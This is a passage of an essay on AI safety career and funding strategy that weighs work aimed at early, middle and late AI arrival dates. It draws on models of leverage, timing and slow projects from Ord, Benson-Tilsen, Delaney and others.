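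However, early risk alone isn't enough to support the conclusion. In the original example, with survival chances of 2%, 40% and 85%, the median catastrophe still comes fairly early, at about the 27th percentile. The early world accounts for 48% of the overall risk in that example and 68% in the optimistic one. But if the worlds are equally neglected, the early world's share of the leverage is 3.5% in the original example and 58% in the optimistic one. Ordinary work can prevent much of the early world's risk only in the optimistic example, so Delaney is right to restrict firefighting to people who think the risk is low.

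A person doesn't have to be very optimistic for the advice to change. Suppose the chances of survival in the early, middle and late worlds start at 2%, 40% and 85%. Multiplying the odds in every world by 3.4 raises them to about 6%, 69% and 95%. With the neglectedness bonus k at 5, the early and middle worlds are then equally good targets, and any further optimism favours the early world. Without the bonus, the multiplier has to be about 11 to make them equal, which gives chances of 18%, 88% and 98%. Two people could therefore agree exactly on how much early arrival lowers the odds and still reach opposite conclusions, because one of them is more hopeful about AI in general.

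### If survival could be 1% or 20%

A person may have no idea whether the early world's chance of survival is 1% or 20%. If k is 5, effort should go to the middle world if the chance is 1% and to the early world if it is 20%.

The expected benefit of work is the average of its benefits in each case, so the person should average the slopes, which are 0.0099 at 1% and 0.16 at 20%. If both cases are equally likely, the average is 0.085, which is above the 0.067 needed to break even. The early world is then about 26% better than the middle one, almost entirely because of the 20% case. Averaging the two log-odds instead gives a survival chance of 4.8%, which is below the threshold and would lead the person to choose the middle world by mistake.

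Effort should favor the early world if a person's credence in the 20% case is at least 38%, or 16% if k is 10. Those who call early worlds doomed therefore have to be fairly sure that the odds are that poor, and a best guess of 1% isn't enough. The same rule covers problems that might be impossible. The Global Priorities Project multiplies the value of the work by the probability that the problem is solvable, which is equivalent to setting the slope to zero in the impossible case.

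Uncertainty about the middle world's odds also matters, and usually favors the early world. Suppose the middle world's 40% is an average of two equally likely possibilities, 5% and 75%. Its mean slope is then 0.12 instead of 0.24, which lowers the early world's threshold from 7% to 3.4%.

Learning whether the early chance was 1% or 20% before choosing a target would raise the person's expected impact by about a third, compared with aiming at the early world without knowing. Cotton-Barratt thought better estimates could have strategic value for the same reason. In his survey, replacing one colleague's answers with another's could turn a clear preference for the soon problem into a clear preference for the later one. Few events before 2030 are likely to settle the question, though, so most people will have to choose while still uncertain.

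### Large programmes and many people moving at once

The break-even condition applies to one additional person, whose work hardly moves a world along its curve. A large programme can move an early world off the flat part of its curve. Suppose a programme would double the odds of survival in the middle world. If the fivefold advantage lasted throughout, the programme would double the odds in the early world five times, multiplying them by 32. Its managers should then aim at the early world if that world's chance of survival without the programme was more than about 1%.

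But a programme that size would lose much of the advantage. If the middle world already has five times as much work and the odds are proportional to total work, enough new work to double the middle world's total would multiply the early world's by six. The odds there would rise sixfold instead of 32-fold, and the threshold would return to about 7%, because the diminishing returns almost exactly cancel the steeper curve. Cook and Corlouer found a similar "sweet spot" for funders. Funders who can reach the steep part of the curve should spend quickly until they get there, while those who will stay on the flat bottom whatever they spend should spend more steadily.

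Diminishing returns also limit how many people should follow the same advice. If an early world has a 10% chance of survival, which is above the threshold, the next few people should aim at it, but not everyone should. If the odds are proportional to total work, the early and middle worlds become equally good targets once work on early arrival reaches about 2.6 times its original level.

Below the threshold, people leaving the early world does little to raise the value of working on it. Suppose it has a 5% chance of survival and half of the people working on it leave for the middle world. Its chance of survival falls to 2.6%, where the curve is only about half as steep. This nearly cancels the gain from having half as many people, so the leverage of one more person rises by just 5%, which gives people little reason to return. Those who left because they believed the early world was doomed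 would have lowered its odds, and could easily take the lower odds as confirmation.

The move would still be right on these figures, but it would raise the overall chance of survival by only 0.2 percentage points, a gain of 0.8 from the middle world minus a loss of 0.6 from the early one. Near the threshold, even a large reallocation changes that chance little, and an error of a few points in the baseline could turn the gain into a loss.

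For the field as a whole, how to divide effort is a more useful question than which world is best. If log-odds rise with the logarithm of the work done for each world, and the slopes stay roughly fixed, effort is best divided in proportion to q × p(1 − p) × v. In the original example, with survival worth the same everywhere, the middle world should receive about 17 times as much work as the early one. The middle world's share includes all the work done for it between now and the 2030s, much of it by people who haven't joined the field yet. People working today should therefore give early arrival more of their time than its share of the total suggests.

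Multiplier puts 44% of leverage-adjusted importance before 2029, but leaves open whether the field's present allocation is especially far from those weights. If the allocation is close to them, the next person gains little by moving in either direction. A pessimist who puts early survival at 2% would still conclude that far too much effort goes to early arrival, unless work for the middle world is going to grow about 17-fold.

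## Whether work for later dates can wait

Even if work aimed at intermediate timelines does more good than work aimed at short ones, it doesn't follow that anyone should start it today. A reader made this point in a comment on the forum version of Delaney's list. If AI comes late, people can do the work for late arrival later and lose little by waiting, but they have to do the work for early arrival now. So they should prepare for early arrival first and turn to later dates afterwards, if they still can.

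### Choosing an order as well as a world

This reply can be right even if all four premises of the doomed-worlds objection are true. In the three-world example, the middle world was 3.4 times as good a target as the early one, even when one person added five times as much to the log-odds of survival in the early world. If three years of work on early arrival is worth 1, a three-year project for the middle world is worth 3.4. Someone who does the early work first and the project afterwards achieves 4.4 in expectation, while someone who starts with the project achieves 3.4 and is then too late for the early work. Postponing the project loses nothing if AI arrives early, because the project would have been useless in that case.

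However, this assumes that the person has only one worthwhile project for the middle world. If a second one is just as good, someone who starts on the first now can finish both in six years and achieve 6.8. Let d be the share of the first project's value that a three-year wait destroys, and r the value of the second project as a fraction of the first. Early work should come first if

1 > 3.4 × (d + r),

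which means that d and r together must be below about 29%. If every further year of work for the middle world is as useful as the last, r is close to one and the reply fails. It works for someone with one important task that will keep, and little else to do for later dates.

The reply is appealing partly because many more people will be available to do the later work. The fivefold advantage already includes this increase, so the increase isn't an additional reason to wait.

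Donors can't avoid the choice by funding work for early arrival first, because the money they spend on it is gone by 2030. For them, the reply supports saving money meant for later dates if it will buy as much then, but it doesn't support spending that money on early arrival.

### What a delay costs

How much a project loses by waiting depends on the kind of work. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord explained why some work is worth more if done later. A researcher might spend ten years on AI safety and then learn that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. For work like that, d is negative because waiting increases its value.

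He expected other work to be worth more if done early. Training and correcting a mistaken strategy both help for longer if they happen sooner. Movement building can compound, so an hour spent on it early might produce a hundred hours of work later.

Delaying a growth project can greatly reduce its benefit because growth compounds. If a field grows by 10 to 25% a year, the range Forethought reports for effective altruism, a project that starts three years late will have generated 25 to 49% less work by any given date. At growth above about 12% a year, the loss exceeds the 29% threshold, and the project shouldn't wait even if the person has nothing else to do for later dates. The loss is smaller if the field will soon have reached most of the people who are easily interested. Ord also warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it collapse.

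He was least certain about serial work. It has to start early enough to finish, but he didn't know how early, and the business examples he knew of suggested a couple of years at most. Some serial work clearly takes longer, such as raising a genetically engineered generation to adulthood.

Ord concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on strategy, training and growth, and leave more of the specialised research until afterwards. At the time, the median expert in a survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. That decade is now over, so for anyone who takes arrival by 2030 seriously, his reasoning now favours direct work. Training and growth still have time to be useful if AI arrives in 2038.

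Preparation for later dates is safest when it can serve many purposes. Multiplier notes that a master's degree remains useful if AI does not arrive before 2029, even though its holder misses the years when the field is most neglected. Research designed for a late arrival has the same drawback and is harder to aim well. That favours learning general skills now and postponing the most speculative research, unless that research takes many years.

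### Ord's case for slow projects

Ord has argued more recently that people who work on transformative AI probably undervalue projects that take five years or more. His examples include founding a research field or an organisation, training promising students, completing a PhD, writing a book and rising through a government department. Most of these achieve less than quicker alternatives over three years but can achieve far more over ten.

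Ord draws on his own career. In 2009, he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. More than 10,000 people have since joined, and he estimates that founding it has had thousands of times the impact he would have had by donating alone. About ten years ago, he met Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found a field called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared AGI was too close. He now considers the book one of the best things he has done.

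A new book would take about five years to have a real impact, including the time to plan, publish and circulate it. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI arriving in that time at about one in five. The book therefore keeps 80% of the expected value it would have with no deadline, and only has to be 1.25 times as good as a quick project to be the better choice.

The discount is larger on shorter timelines. With Kokotajlo's March median of 2030, a five-year project would keep less than half its value. For someone at the top of the November range, who sees a 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, the project would keep at most 35% of its value, so it would have to be at least 2.9 times as good as a fast one.

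Ord's calculation also counts the book's full value even if AI arrives just after the five years. The benefits might instead come evenly over the following ten years and stop when AI arrives. If the chance of AI arriving is the same each year and comes to one in five over five years, the book then keeps about 65% of its value.

Ord concedes that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later. This raises the value of direct work today, sometimes by more than the risk of finishing too late lowers the value of slow work. If neglectedness makes quick work three times as valuable, then to match it, his five-year project has to be 3.75 times as good as the quick one would be without that increase, and the project with a 35% chance of finishing in time has to be 8.6 times as good. He accepts that deadlines rule out many slow projects. He guesses that if a person's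 best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after taking AI timelines into account.

His examples show that slow projects can have enormous effects, but not how often they do. He chose successes, and all of them had time to succeed because transformative AI had not yet arrived. Someone choosing a project today also has to allow for the projects that failed, such as organisations that never grew and books that few people read.

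Ord's case becomes stronger if the doomed-worlds objection is right. In the three-world example, a slow project that finishes too late for the early world misses 25% of the probability but only 3.5% of the leverage, or 15% if each person adds five times as much to the log-odds in that world. The share of leverage is smaller because other work would achieve little in the early world too.

### A solution that takes decades

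Benson-Tilsen applies similar reasoning to his much slower project of raising human intelligence. He calls it an out, and says a newcomer might be the third person working on it, compared with perhaps the 3,000th in AI safety. He argues in his *FAQ* that even someone who expects AGI soon should value finishing this project ten years earlier.

Suppose that AGI has the same chance h of arriving in each year, provided it has not arrived already. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after t years is (1 − h)^t. If AGI is certain to cause catastrophe before the solution is ready and harmless afterwards, bringing the solution forward from year 50 to year 40 reduces total risk by

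(1 − h)^40 − (1 − h)^50.

This is the chance that AGI arrives between those two dates. The *FAQ* gives the results for 5% and 10%, and the same formula gives the result for 20%.

| Yearly chance of AGI | Median wait | No AGI by year 40 | No AGI by year 50 | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.96 points |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 0.013% | 0.001% | 0.012 points |

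A reduction of five percentage points would be extraordinary for any project, and even one point would be very large. But doubling the yearly chance from 10% to 20% makes the benefit about 80 times smaller. On the shortest timelines, the project would have to finish much sooner. At 20% a year, bringing a solution forward from year 30 to year 20 gives a reduction of about one point.

*The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), which the *FAQ* recommends for a more detailed model, allows for uncertainty about how long a project will take. Its general formula for the benefit of starting at time s₁ instead of s₂ is

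∫ f(t) × [F(t + s₂) − F(t + s₁)] dt.

Here f(t) is the probability density for the project taking t years, and F is the chance that AGI has arrived by a given date. For each possible project length, the formula calculates the chance that AGI arrives between the two finishing dates, then averages those chances.

In the main example, people with amplified intelligence can't solve alignment for the first 20 years after the amplification method exists. They then work through ten stages, one after another, that take two years each on average, so the whole process takes 40 years on average. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, having the method in 5 years instead of 10 reduces risk by 2.3 percentage points. The reduction is about 0.4 percentage points if the yearly chance is 10%, and 0.006 if it is 20%.

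### Testing the hazard-rate calculation

A constant yearly chance of AGI poorly describes many people's short timelines. At 20% a year, there is only about a one-in-8,000 chance that AGI takes more than 40 years, and few forecasters are that sure it will come sooner. Kokotajlo's 80% interval runs past 2050. People usually expect AGI soon because they think current methods will lead to it, so if those methods fail, the yearly chance should fall.

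Suppose there is an 80% chance that current methods are enough for AGI, in which case it has a 20% chance of arriving each year. If they aren't enough, the yearly chance is only 2%. The median wait is then just over four years. Yet having a solution by year 40 instead of year 50 reduces risk by 1.6 percentage points, almost all of it from the case where current methods aren't enough. If the yearly chance were instead constant at 16.4%, this forecast's first-year figure, the reduction would be only 0.06 points. A small amount of doubt about short timelines can therefore make a slow project about 25 times as valuable.

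The other main assumption is that the project is certain to work and that AGI would certainly cause catastrophe without it. More generally, the gain is 5.2 points multiplied by the chance that the project succeeds and by the chance that AGI would otherwise cause catastrophe. If both chances are 50%, the gain falls to 1.3 points. If the late world has an 85% chance of survival without the project, as in the three-world example, even a project that is sure to work gains only 0.8 points. Benson-Tilsen's argument therefore appeals most to people who think alignment is too hard to solve with present human abilities at any date. They tend to reject premise 3, that some later worlds have middling chances of survival without such a project.

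*The benefit of intervening sooner* also treats AGI's arrival as independent of the project. Benson-Tilsen suspects that a credible plan to raise human intelligence might weaken the case for building AGI, though probably not by much. The project could also increase the risk, which his *FAQ* acknowledges but does not examine. For instance, more intelligent people might build dangerous AI faster. Someone deciding whether to join also has to estimate how much they could speed the project up, since ten years would be a large speedup.

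Starting a fixed-length project three years later delays its completion by three years. If AI has a constant yearly chance h of arriving, the delay multiplies the project's value by (1 − h)³. The loss is 14% if h is 5%, 27% if h is 10% and 49% if h is 20%. Shorter timelines make a slow project worth much less, but they also increase the share of its remaining value lost by starting late. People with shorter timelines who still think the project is worth doing therefore have less reason to put it off.

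Benson-Tilsen also appeals to regret. He wishes he had begun this work a decade ago instead of struggling with alignment, and expects people in ten years to regret not having started in 2026. But they can regret it only if they are still alive, so the argument leaves out most of the worlds where early work was needed. Ord warns against fearing the opposite regret, of having wasted years on a project that AI makes obsolete. A project can be the right choice even if it looks foolish afterwards, and judging a choice by either regret leaves out how likely each outcome was.

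### Leaving unfinished research to AI

Slow research might also help if AI arrives early. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that research can be useful even if human researchers don't finish it. Once AI systems can do research, people could direct them to continue an incomplete agenda. Without an agenda to continue, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to investigate. The argument applies especially to agent foundations, the theoretical study of goals and rational decision-making, which human researchers may need decades to put to practical use.

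For example, suppose that AI does the equivalent of 30,000 researcher-years of safety work just before the critical point. Suppose also that human theorists spend ten researcher-years developing a theory, and that people use it to redirect 1% of the AI's work to a better direction, where each year of work achieves 10% more. That adds the equivalent of 30 researcher-years, three times what the theorists put in. If there is less than a one-in-three chance that anyone will use the theory, the theorists would have done better to spend those ten researcher-years on ordinary research.

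Readers mainly disagreed about whether anyone would use the work. One argued that AI agents will pursue an agenda only if company leaders choose it or let the agents choose it. This reader concluded that theorists should try to make their work credible to those leaders, and perhaps seek positions where they can supervise AI researchers. Another replied that outsiders could use publicly available models, since at least one leading company would probably keep selling access.

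Others doubted that public access would be enough. Companies might keep most of their computing power for their own research, and restrict their strongest models once criminals could use them for cyberattacks. A model only 90 days behind the best might also be far less capable if progress had become very fast. Theorists can prepare for this by building relationships with companies, although that leaves less time for theory.

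One reader objected that short timelines still cut the value of long-horizon research by perhaps a factor of ten, because the same people could be studying current models or working on policy instead. The reader also worried that a flawed agenda would entrench bad ideas, and that theorists might like the argument because it justifies what they already do. Another reader thought AI was becoming harder to correct as it became more powerful, so people couldn't trust it with alignment research at all.

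The August test of AI agents as safety researchers gives the sceptics some support, because starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. But the test used problems with established benchmarks. Agent foundations has few benchmarks, so human groundwork may matter more there, and it is also harder to tell whether the AI has continued the work correctly. Theorists who want AI to take over their research could therefore prioritize defining the question and the standards for a good answer over producing partial answers.

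It also makes sense to start now on work that AI won't be able to speed up. One reader gave the comparison of ageing research, where AI might analyse data very quickly but someone still has to follow the same people for years to collect it. Studies of how institutions or users adapt to AI may be similar. Another reader expected AI to make engineering easy before other kinds of research, which would make engineering-heavy projects better candidates for delay.

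### Who should plan for which date

Different kinds of work pay off on different timescales, so a field with one shared forecast should still have people preparing for several dates.

| Kind of work | Timelines where it is most valuable | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and governance inside AI companies | Very short | Delaney |
| US government policy | Almost any | Delaney |
| Policy in China and in middle powers | Medium and long | Delaney |
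| Investing in today's leading AI companies | Short | Forethought |
| Outreach to high-school and college students | Long | Forethought |
| Supporting candidates for state or junior national office | Long | Forethought |

Investing in today's leading AI companies suits short timelines better, because a slump or new competitors could reduce their value before advanced AI arrives if it arrives late. Backing candidates for junior office suits long timelines, since they need years to reach positions where they can influence national policy.

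Career stage matters for similar reasons, and two people who agree on the forecast can reasonably choose different targets. Suppose an engineer at a leading company and a student both accept the figures in the three-world example. A given increase in log-odds is then worth about 17 times as much in the middle world as in the early one. The engineer might be able to increase the log-odds 20 times as much in the early world as in the middle one, because the company will listen now and may not in ten years. The early world is then a slightly better target for the engineer, even though it has only a 2% chance of survival. The student might add only half as much in the early world as in the middle one, so the middle world is about 34 times as good a target for the student.

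Waiting also affects them differently. If 2029 arrives without transformative AI, the engineer can move to other work with more experience. A student who left university to work on an emergency in 2027 may have lost years of training that are harder to make up. But if all the field's students and researchers began long training at once, they would produce less research in the meantime for others to build on.

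Ord would prefer that governments and the field as a whole make sure somebody is preparing for every plausible arrival date, while individuals specialise. He thinks people who can achieve something now should carry on, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't give it up. He also thinks governments give far too little attention to early arrival, but suspects that AI safety professionals may already focus on it too much.

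People choosing individually may divide the work badly. Benson-Tilsen argues that they choose the most important area without knowing how many others have chosen it, because nobody has written down the field's full allocation. If everyone correctly concludes that slow work is less valuable than fast work, almost nobody may end up doing the slow work, even though the first few people there might achieve more than the next few hundred elsewhere. Large funders can correct some of this because they see many projects at once. One strategist with fairly short timelines wanted them to plan for the full range of dates, including by funding AI safety work in China that would matter mainly if AI arrived late.
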